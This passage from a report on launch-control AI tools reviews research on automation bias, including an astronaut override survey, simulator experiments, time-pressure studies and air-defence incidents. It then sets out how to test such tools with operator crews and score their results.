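Astronauts who might have to live with AI want to be able to overrule it, according to a survey in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026). The survey ran in June and July 2025 and targeted 123 astronauts and analog astronauts (people who take part in simulated missions on Earth). Twenty-seven people started it and 25 finished. They considered scenarios of increasing severity, starting with an AI that managed cabin pressure, temperature and supplies.

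None of them favoured fully autonomous decision-making. They preferred an AI that assisted under human supervision, and considered it essential that a human could always override it. They also wanted the AI to explain itself, and demanded greater reliability in more dangerous scenarios. They would accept more risk from an AI that helped with scientific experiments than from one that ran life support or navigation.

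The sample of 25 is small, although it covers about a fifth of the 123 people in the target group. If 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. People also chose whether to take part, so the sample wasn't random, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Anderson didn't collect demographic data, to protect the respondents' anonymity.

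The survey was about long missions far from Earth, where a message to Mars and back can take 40 minutes. Launch controllers have colleagues in the same room and can usually scrub the launch, so they might want something different. The survey also asked people what they would like and did not measure how well they would use an override. Anderson argues separately that a manual override must always exist and that launch decisions need human oversight. NASA's standard makes an exception to manual override when taking manual control would itself be catastrophic.

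Every respondent wanted to help develop and train the AI systems they would use. A launch company could let its console engineers do this, since they could say which sensors they already distrust and what they look at instead.

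## Automation bias under time pressure

An override protects a launch only if somebody notices that the software is wrong. Experiments with students, pilots and doctors have measured how often people fail to notice. People may miss a problem the tool didn't report (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error). None of these experiments took place in launch control, and only a few compared people under time pressure with people who had plenty of time.

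### Why people stop checking

Checking a tool's advice takes attention that an operator could spend on something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably.

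People also learn to trust a tool that is usually right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a loop in which good advice raises trust, higher trust leads to less checking, and nothing bad happens as long as the advice stays good. Suppose a tool is right 99 times out of 100 and a proper check takes 20 seconds. Someone who never checks saves about 33 minutes over 100 pieces of advice and sees no harm in it until they follow the one that is wrong.

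*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 between users' stated trust in an AI and how often they relied on it when they shouldn't have. Low trust correlated even more strongly with rejecting good advice.

Sharing a job can also make each person less careful. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An operator may treat software as a member of the group and leave part of the watching to it.

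### Missed events and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied these errors for several years with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. In one experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

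Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still raised the overall score, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. With it, students got about 11 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a routine mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. A lost rocket may cost hundreds of times as much as a scrub, so a launch company could easily buy a tool that improves its engineers' average accuracy but leaves the company worse off.

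These students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6), as did those who believed it made their responses more accurate. The correlations don't show whether these attitudes came before the errors, because a student who had stopped watching the gauges might later have described this as off-loading.

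In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested an aid for a decision with larger consequences, choosing which Tomahawk cruise missile to redirect to a new target in flight. The US Navy was developing a version of the missile that allowed this. Sixty-four students studied a printed table of missiles and targets and circled their choice while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. Each student did this once with icons ranking the three best choices and once without. For half of them, the ranking was wrong because it left out intelligence information that the students had but the algorithm couldn't use.

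The icons made students faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students were right significantly less often when the ranking was wrong than when it was correct. Cummings and Guerlain don't report how well students without icons handled the same extra intelligence, so the harder problem may explain some of the errors. They judged the risk serious enough that their next prototype listed the missiles that could reach a target but didn't rank them.

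### Looking at the data without taking it in

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues come closer to a control room. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, they had to find the cause and order the right repair while also recording carbon dioxide levels and responding to a communications check. Fourteen students worked without help. The others had an aid that named the cause of each fault, in one of three versions:

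| What the aid did | Students who accepted its wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Named the cause | 6 of 14 |
| Named the cause and listed the steps to take | 7 of 14 |
| Named the cause, listed the steps and carried them out once the student agreed | 5 of 14 |

The wrong diagnosis came after 18 correct ones in a row. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid found the true cause of the same fault.

More automation made the students faster without clearly changing how many accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those whose aid carried out the repair settled on a diagnosis in an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other aided groups. They also skipped more of the steps needed to check the most complicated faults. The lack of a clear difference in how many accepted the wrong diagnosis partly disagrees with the icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which wrong advice did more damage when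 the display told pilots what to do. With 14 students per group, Manzey and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three versions of the aid also gave the same wrong diagnosis, so a student who believed it had made the important mistake before any list of steps could matter.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on the conflicting readings, while those who missed it spent no longer than before.

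In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the students had seen. Eleven had accepted a wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

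In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots whose airline-style computerised cockpits gave them misleading cues. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that hadn't been there.

Requiring a launch engineer to open the raw data before accepting a tool's advice may therefore achieve little. A computer log would record the check, and the engineer would sincerely believe they had made it. Having the engineer read the value aloud might work better, since a colleague could then compare it with the limit, but none of these experiments tested that.

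### What a deadline changes

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, compared a short deadline with a long one. It analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who matched missiles to missions on a screen and could either do so by hand or ask the software for a plan. The software's plans always met the firm requirements, such as the right type of warhead, but usually weren't the best available.

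In the easier trial, participants had five minutes. In the harder one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of heavier software use were twice as high in the harder trial, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.4. (Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance to 67%.) Neither the quality of the plans nor the usual sequence of actions changed significantly.

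The new orders gave people a reason to ask for a new plan besides the lack of time, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase. The software never broke a firm requirement, so the experiment measured how often people used it, not whether they would accept a serious mistake. Time pressure can evidently also keep people from using a helpful tool, since several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best result in the harder trial came from someone who took the software's plan and then improved the assignment of a pair of missiles.

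A more recent experiment tested specialists on a task from their own field. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, again with an AI's estimate on the screen. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round.

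The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI. If *I* is the estimate a person made alone, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the final answer, the weight given to the AI is

*w* = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and a weight of 1 means adopting its answer. A pathologist who estimated 20% without the AI, saw its estimate of 40% and settled on 35% would have a weight of 15/(5 + 15), or 0.75.

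| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The countdown made people rely more on the AI, but it didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, the final answer was further from the truth with the countdown than without it. The AI improved accuracy on average, so people had some reason to rely on it.

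Rosbach and colleagues found only 19 overturned judgments in each condition, so they could have missed a modest effect of time pressure on how often this happened. Because nobody repeated the task without the AI, the experiment also can't separate the AI's influence from changes that some people would probably have made after two weeks anyway.

As in the older experiments, some people followed wrong advice when they were capable of the right answer. The 7% rate of overturned judgments can't be compared with the 36–50% of Manzey's students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, because the 7% is a share of all the pathologists' judgments, including those for which the AI was right, whereas the students' figure covers only responses to a single wrong diagnosis.

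Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) suggests that more reliance can help. In earlier work by Rice and Keller, people with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well or better. In the 2013 experiment, the benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

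A simple model shows why the difficulty matters. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *h* the share in which the person would be right alone, and *u* the share in which the person follows the tool. If the choice to follow has nothing to do with who is right, overall accuracy is

*u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *h*.

If a deadline raises *u*, the share of cases in which a person follows the tool, accuracy changes by that increase times (*r* − *h*), the tool's accuracy minus the person's. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time on both hard and easy targets, and a hurried person is right 70% of the time on hard ones. Following the tool in another 20% of cases then improves accuracy on hard targets by four percentage points. On easy targets, where the same person is right 95% of the time, the same increase reduces accuracy by one point.

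Deciding how much to rely on a tool during a launch countdown means considering the harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as how often the tool is right. If one countdown in 200 has a fatal fault, a broken tool that never raises an alert is right 99.5% of the time. Engineers who relied on it more as time ran out would improve their average accuracy, but they would lose the rocket in the countdown with the fault.

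There is less evidence on language models under deadlines. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved their own opinions towards those in its suggestions, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people had one hour to build a web application with AI tools of their choice and another 20 had four hours. The researchers wanted to validate a new measure of reliance, and they assumed from earlier studies that the shorter limit would increase reliance. A higher score in the one-hour group would therefore support the measure, but it would be weak evidence about deadlines. An hour of programming is also very different from having a minute to judge a pressure reading.

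### Patriot and Aegis

Organisations affect how much their people rely on tools. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Operators can identify and engage targets by hand, approve each engagement after the software identifies the target, or let the system fire by itself unless somebody stops it.

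In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and noted that operators have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. Critics said that training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews another reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had confirmed the engagement, but this didn't prevent the mistake.

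The Navy tended to rely more on people than on automation. Several trained sailors worked to identify each radar track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might not be working properly.

In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

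This comparison is evidence about training and organisation, but it isn't an experiment. The incidents were few and happened 15 years apart in different wars, and Kahn and colleagues exclude time constraints from their brief. The Patriot cases show that an approval step can become a formality if people practise approving. The *Vincennes* case shows that sceptical training may not solve the problem, since a stressed crew can also disregard correct information.

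A launch company could repeat the Patriot mistake in its rehearsals. If the tool gives correct advice in every simulated countdown, engineers only practise agreeing with it. The procedures would still require human approval, but the engineers would have very little experience of rejecting the tool's advice.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Letting people experience a tool's failure is the best-supported way to reduce automation bias. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them saw it give another at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because only 11 students in total accepted the wrong diagnosis.

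The students lost much of their trust in the aid after its early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for them to regain it. As their trust recovered, they kept checking 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the other students, and didn't take significantly longer to respond. This is encouraging for a launch team, which needs its engineers both to use the tool and to check it. But the session lasted about two hours at most, and a launch team would want the effect to last for months.

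Warnings alone did less. Manzey and colleagues explicitly told their students to check the diagnoses, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid in the first experiment still accepted a wrong one. Skitka compared three kinds of instruction in an experiment with 144 students. The average number of wrong instructions they followed, out of six, was:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| "You can check the aid" | 3.84 |
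| "You must check the aid" | 3.31 |
| An explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Students who received the explanation followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than those who received the other two kinds of training, but they still followed 43% of them. The explanation didn't significantly reduce the number of events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no significant effect on either kind of error.

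The same experiment also tested whether adding a second person helped. Forty-eight students worked alone, and 96 worked in pairs, with both partners responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs did no better than the students working alone on missed events or wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other work, so a partner with no other task might have helped more. Even so, the result counts against assuming that two people watching the same screen will catch twice as much as one.

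When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Some pilots felt accountable regardless of what they were told, and they checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and it may mean either that feeling responsible made pilots careful or that careful pilots tend to feel responsible. The experiment therefore gives a launch company little reason to expect that assigning accountability will make people feel accountable.

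The evidence on forcing a delay is less direct. In its review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing an AI's advice before and after people gave their own answer. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster when they saw the advice first. Over-reliance on advice shown afterwards rose marginally under pressure, so asking for an answer first may protect people less when they are hurried.

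More thinking time can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at rejecting wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. They chose how long to take, so harder cases might explain both patterns. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the software waited a fixed time for a veto before acting. People spent more time checking its diagnosis, perhaps because they had nothing to gain by approving early. A fixed pause before a readiness poll, when the team has time to spare, might have the same effect.

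The road-salting study described earlier found that people were more willing to trust and follow a warning when it came with a stated probability. That helps when the warning is right, but a remedy for automation bias also has to help people reject a wrong one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging tutoring decisions followed wrong AI suggestions more often when the AI gave written reasoning, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. In a launch, an explanation that points to a second sensor would probably meet that condition, while a paragraph about a pattern across 40 sensors would not.

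### What carries over to launch teams

Most of these experiments used students, who had at most a few hours' experience with the task and lost nothing by being wrong. Launch engineers may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts did show the bias on a realistic task, the evidence was much weaker. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight.

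But experience doesn't always prevent automation bias, as the pilots in the icing experiment and the crew of the *Vincennes* showed. An engineer who knows an engine well may also be new to the software that monitors it. Twenty years of reading pressure curves would help them recognise a bad reading, but wouldn't teach them which faults a new model tends to miss.

Engineers will hardly ever learn from real countdowns that the software can miss a fault. The hypothetical tool from the discussion of alert thresholds misses 5% of faults in a system where one countdown in 200 has a fault, so it would miss a fault once in 4,000 countdowns. At 100 launches a year, that is once in 40 years, so most engineers would never see it happen during their careers.

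Launch teams rehearse, however, and trainers can include as many failures as they want, so the best-supported remedy, exposing people to the tool's failures in training, is unusually practical for them. The simulated failures should include missing alerts as well as wrong ones. Manzey and colleagues tested experience with a wrong diagnosis, where the risk is an error of commission (acting on bad advice). A launch team can't assume that the same training would make engineers look for faults the tool hasn't reported.

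A larger launch team helps only if its members have separate evidence. Skitka's pairs watched the same instruments and the same aid. If a new tool sends one combined answer to every console before engineers have looked at their own data, a room of 28 people may behave more like one of those pairs.

Launch engineers have an advantage over many of the people in these experiments because they can stop the countdown. An engineer with a doubt can call a hold without identifying the fault or finding the right repair. That authority wouldn't have helped the four students who remembered the wrong readings, because they had no doubt to act on.

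Engineers have little time to check a warning in the last half-minute before liftoff. The students in Manzey's study took 21 to 28 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the aid's help, longer than the STS-93 team had between the false hydrogen reading and liftoff. An engineer that close to liftoff would do better to obey a tool's warning than to check it.

Launch teams also face a pressure that these experiments mostly lacked, because everybody in the room has worked towards a "go". *Just a Bit Biased* (2024), from the FAA's aviation safety magazine, lists plan continuation error alongside automation bias among the common biases that affect pilots. Plan continuation error means carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to abandon it, such as flying on towards an airport as the weather worsens. If a tool wrongly reported a healthy rocket ten minutes before the launch window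 closed, both biases would lead the team towards the "go" it was hoping for.

High stakes won't necessarily make people more sceptical of advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Pressure to launch could have a different effect on warnings, because a team that wants to go has a motive to dismiss a "no-go". Automation bias would then be a smaller danger than distrust of the software, and the engineers who trusted it too little would be the most likely to launch when they shouldn't.

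## How to test the tool with operators in the loop

Serious faults are rare in real countdowns, so a launch company has to create them in an operator-in-the-loop test. In this test, real operators use the tool in a realistic simulated countdown, and testers measure the people and software together. This requires many people whose time is scarce, so it makes sense to find the software's own mistakes first. A company could start by replaying past countdowns, then run the tool silently alongside live ones. After that, operators would use it in simulated countdowns and finally in a full rehearsal.

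### Replaying past countdowns

In a replay, engineers feed measurements recorded during a past countdown into the tool at the original speed and log its answers. They can repeat the same countdown after every change to the software. The recordings also contain noise and dropouts that a simulated countdown may lack.

During a test countdown, the tool must receive only the data that existed at each moment. Researchers deleted false field-mill readings from an 18-year record, which made it better for studying the weather but easier for a tool than a real countdown. Developers also have to keep the test countdowns out of the training data, since a model may do well on a countdown just because it learned from it.

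A replay of the first STS-93 attempt would give the tool the false hydrogen reading at T-15 seconds. Engineers could check how quickly its advice appeared and whether it changed when the normal sample arrived seven seconds later. They couldn't find out what a launch team would have done with the advice, because a recording doesn't respond to operators. If an operator called a hold a minute earlier than the original team did, the recorded data would continue unchanged.

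### Running silently beside a live count

In silent running, the tool receives live data during a real countdown, but nobody involved in the launch decision sees its output. This tests the data links and shows whether the software crashes or falls behind. It also measures the false alarm rate well. If the tool raises no alerts in 100 healthy countdowns, that rate is probably below 3%.

Silent running reveals much less about missed faults. Suppose one countdown in 200 has a serious fault. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 5% of them, it would have to catch 59 faults in a row, which would take about 11,800 countdowns, or 118 years at 100 launches a year.

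After each launch, engineers who haven't seen the tool's answer should examine the telemetry and decide whether a fault was present, because a successful launch doesn't show which answers were right.

The company must also decide in advance what happens if the silent tool detects a danger that the launch team has missed. If an observer may warn the team, the company is already using an untested tool. If the observer must stay quiet, they may have to watch a launch go ahead with a warning on the screen. Storing the output unseen until after the launch spares the observer this choice, but the launch is no safer because the team still doesn't get the warning.

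### Simulated countdowns

NASA already has most of what an operator-in-the-loop test needs. *NASA EGS Launch Team begins EM-1 countdown simulations* (Sloss, 2019) describes how operators prepared for the mission that became Artemis I by using their launch software while computers called emulators imitated the rocket and ground equipment. NASA planned eight formal simulations of fuelling and ten of the terminal count, the last part of the countdown. These "run for record" simulations counted towards the certification operators needed to sit at a console on launch day.

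In between, the team held smaller exercises called "Green Card sims", which covered one system at a time. The trainers handed engineers written problems instead of feeding data to their screens, according to Sloss. Written problems are a simple way to test whether engineers understand a new tool's advice, but they can't test whether engineers would notice it on a busy console.

For the larger simulations, a separate training team prepares the faults. John Apfelbaum, who led that work, told NASA that each scenario must start with a physically plausible failure of a real component. His team works out the cause, the later effects and the procedures the launch team should follow. In a fuelling simulation, the problem might be a hydrogen leak, a fire or an erratic temperature sensor on an engine. The emulators let the launch team practise with malfunctioning equipment, misleading data, or both.

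Heiney reported from a simulation in February 2020 that only the training team and a few trusted colleagues know in advance what will happen. If something really breaks, managers can declare a "sim anomaly" so that everyone knows the problem isn't part of the exercise. Afterwards, the operators stay at their consoles with their headsets on and discuss every problem.

To test a decision support tool, the testers would have to control the tool's answer as well as the rocket's condition. They could find inputs that make the real software fail, or write a false answer directly to the screen. Real failures are more convincing, but a scripted answer lets the testers show every crew the same mistake at the same moment.

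Simulations designed for training may give biased results when used to test the tool. Most NASA training simulations end before liftoff, because the team needs to practise making the rocket safe after a cutoff. Operators who expect a cutoff will probably look harder for a reason to stop than they would on launch day, so the test may understate false gos and overstate false no-gos.

Emulators also reproduce only behaviour that engineers have modelled. If developers trained the tool on data from the same emulator, the tool might recognise quirks that a real rocket doesn't have. Testers should create at least some faults with a different model, or adapt them from recordings.

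In December 2024, NASA tested an upgrade to its launch software with the launch team. According to NASA's *Artemis Launch Team Successfully Test Upgraded Launch Software*, engineers first checked that the software could handle many inputs at once. The team then simulated a countdown from T-2 hours 30 minutes, including the switch for an abort on the launch pad. The upgrade wasn't an AI tool, but checking the software under load before the simulation would also suit one, because a crash during the simulation would waste the whole team's day.

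### The full rehearsal

The last stage is a wet dress rehearsal, in which the team fuels the real rocket and counts down almost to ignition. The Artemis I team planned to stop the count at 9.8 seconds, according to Costa, in *Kennedy's Artemis I Team Readies for NASA's Historic Launch*. A few months earlier, the team had earned its certification in a simulation that combined fuelling and the terminal count. That day, preparations began at 5 a.m. and the debriefs ended at 8 p.m. A new tool should go through a day like that, because operators who check its advice carefully in the morning may not do so in the evening.

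Only a rehearsal with real propellant shows whether the tool can handle readings from cold pipes and valves, but it is a poor time to inject faults. A false reading could hide a real leak in a fuelled rocket, and deliberately making the tool give a wrong "go" would be hard to justify. The team could more safely switch off the tool's display for an agreed period and see who notices. Even a full rehearsal omits parts of a real launch. Starlust's *The anomalies NASA faced during Artemis II second wet dress rehearsal* reported that no astronauts took part in that rehearsal, so technicians simulated the crew's steps.

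US licensing rules don't explicitly require any of this. Section 450.155 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to have procedures for assessing whether it is ready to fly. These must cover the vehicle, the launch site, safety-critical staff, software and procedures, and the plan for responding to an accident. The company may include "a readiness meeting close in time to flight", but the section doesn't mention a rehearsal, so a company could apparently comply without simulating a countdown.

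Other sections make some testing hard to avoid. Safety-critical staff must have current training, and the company must tell the FAA what standard they have to meet or otherwise show that they are qualified. Section 450.141 applies to software that could endanger the public through intended operation, unintended operation or "non-operation", so it could cover a tool that stops giving output. If the software is safety-critical, a team independent of its developers must test it. A tool that predicts where debris will fall might be safety-critical, while one that monitors a satellite's battery probably wouldn't be.

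### Lessons from aviators and nuclear control rooms

The US Army and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have published tests in which people shared work with imperfect automation. These tests show how to measure the results and where the measurements can mislead, though none involved a launch.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once: watching lights, answering radio calls, keeping a target centred and balancing fuel tanks. When a program estimated that an aviator's workload was too high, it either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. In some sessions, an extra panel explained the estimate. Each aviator completed four 10-minute sessions, one for each combination of takeover method and panel (shown or not), in varied order to spread out the effects of practice. The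 researchers could therefore compare each person with themselves, which is valuable in a small sample.

The simulation sometimes paused and the screen went white while the aviators answered questions about the situation. Their average scores for understanding the situation were 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1 in the two conditions where they controlled the handovers, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when the program did. But one question was about which tasks had been automated, which is easier to remember for aviators who made the handovers themselves. Questions in a launch test should therefore be about the rocket.

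Vogl and colleagues concluded that the extra panel raised workload and made it harder to predict what would happen next, but their table of averages seems to contradict this. Prediction scores were 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Multitasking efficiency, once their reversed scoring is undone, was also higher with the panel. Either the conclusion or the table must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence about explanations. Testers can avoid this problem by writing down before the test whether higher or lower scores are better on each measure.

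The study also had no session without automation, so it could compare four versions of the program but couldn't show whether the aviators did better with any of them than on their own.

The nuclear experiment came closer to a go/no-go decision. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues led 31 people with no experience of running a reactor through two versions of a 45-step emergency procedure on a simulator. At each step, the software evaluated the plant or proposed an action, and the participant had to approve or override its answer. Six of the software's answers in each version were wrong.

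Most participants did the main tasks well. Accuracy was about 94% for checking an instrument's state and 83% for watching a gauge for five minutes. They were also supposed to watch 12 other gauges that the software didn't monitor, but they caught only 58% of the changes on those. They rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100, so they don't seem to have missed changes because they were too busy. A launch test should also include a fault in something that the tool doesn't monitor.

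Watkins and colleagues also calculated how often people depended on the automation, but their figure for the checking task, about 94%, measures accuracy. It adds the correct answers people accepted to the wrong answers they rejected, and rejecting a wrong answer is the opposite of depending on the automation. A launch test needs to count correct and incorrect overrides separately.

The participants were novices, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings about trust may not apply to experienced operators. Earlier work at the same facility found that novices and former reactor operators reported similar workloads on simple procedures. In that work, a former operator on the research team played the senior person in the control room, which kept the participants' experiences comparable. A launch company could use the same method to fill positions it isn't testing.

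### A worked test

In *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) advise testers to use realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones, and to combine several kinds of measurement. The following test applies that advice to a hypothetical tool that monitors the engines and propellant and displays "go" or "no-go". All numbers are illustrative.

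Ten crews take part, each with six certified operators:

- the launch director
- the test director, who controls the clock
- the launch project engineer, who leads discussions of problems and reports the team's recommendation
- a propulsion engineer, who sees the tool's advice
- an engineer watching for hazardous gases
- the sequencer operator

An actor reads scripted reports from the range, the weather officer and the other positions. The propulsion engineer has to pass on any concern by voice, because a warning on one screen doesn't help unless it reaches the launch director.

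Every crew runs 12 short countdowns with the tool and 12 without it. In the runs without it, operators keep their usual displays and alarms, because the tool has to improve on current practice. Half the crews start with the tool and half without. Each set of 12 has six healthy rockets and six faulty ones. The faults are equally difficult in both sets but affect different components, so that crews don't recognise them. At 20 minutes each, the 24 runs take eight hours, spread over two days.

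These are the 12 runs with the tool, using the Artemis II rules for holds:

| Tool's display | Actual condition | When it happens | Best response | Runs per crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "go" | Healthy | Whole count | Continue | 4 |
| Correct "no-go" | Fault | T-8 minutes and T-20 seconds | Stop | 2 |
| Wrong "go" | Fault visible in other readings | T-8 minutes and T-2 minutes | Stop | 2 |
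| Wrong "no-go" | Healthy, with a bad sensor | T-8 minutes and T-4 minutes | Hold, check and resume | 2 |
| Blank | Fault | T-4 minutes | Notice the outage and stop | 1 |
| Correct "no-go", 40 seconds late | Fault | Signs appear at T-60 seconds | Stop before the advice arrives | 1 |

In the last run, the advice appears at T-20 seconds. A crew that acts on the raw readings before T-30 seconds can go back to T-10 minutes and try again, while a crew that waits for the tool has to scrub. The table doesn't include a wrong "no-go" in the final seconds, because operators should obey a warning they have no time to check. Replay and silent running can measure how often such a wrong "no-go" would cause a scrub.

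Crews need practice with the tool before the scored runs. Most of its advice during practice should be correct, as it would be in service, so that its first mistake comes as a surprise. Later mistakes are less realistic tests, because experiments on automation bias found that people were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after they had already seen one. Testers should vary which mistake comes first from crew to crew and report responses to first mistakes separately.

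Half of these rockets have a fault, so crews will be unusually suspicious. Each crew could also sit through one long countdown in which nothing happens until a single wrong "go" near the end. In June, NASA (2026) ran an Artemis III simulation that covered the final five hours, which would be long enough for attention to drift. Some faults should also be harmless, because otherwise a crew could score well by stopping for everything. Participants in mission control training may decide that they can safely ignore a fault, according to Smithsonian magazine's *It’s Almost ‘All Systems Go’ for Artemis 2*.

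### Scoring the crews

Testers need to define their terms exactly, because a phrase such as "the crew caught the fault" could mean that somebody noticed it or that the crew stopped the count.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False go rate | Share of faulty rockets that the crew failed to stop in time |
| False no-go rate | Share of healthy rockets that the crew scrubbed |
| Time to call a hold | Time from the first visible sign of the fault to the spoken call |
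| Correct overrides | Share of wrong advice that the crew rejected |
| Incorrect overrides | Share of correct advice that the crew rejected |
| Workload | Average rating on six scales, including mental effort, time pressure and frustration |
| Awareness | Share of questions about the rocket that operators answered correctly |

If a crew holds for a bad sensor and then resumes in time, the testers should record a delay instead of a false no-go. They should also record whether each stop was reasonable given what the crew could see. The STS-93 cutoff was reasonable by that standard.

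Average response times can mislead because crews that miss the fault and never call a hold have no response time, so testers may leave them out of the average. Testers should also report how many crews called a hold before the deadline. Licensed launch companies must already record their safety-critical voice and data channels during each countdown, and similar recordings in the test would give the time of each call.

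The workload ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that operators complete after a run. The Army aviators' average ratings stayed between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions, even though some measures of performance changed a lot. Vogl and colleagues also asked for a rating from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, but that would interrupt a launch crew in the last minute. Testers should measure awareness in separate runs, because freezing the countdown to ask questions would disturb the timing.

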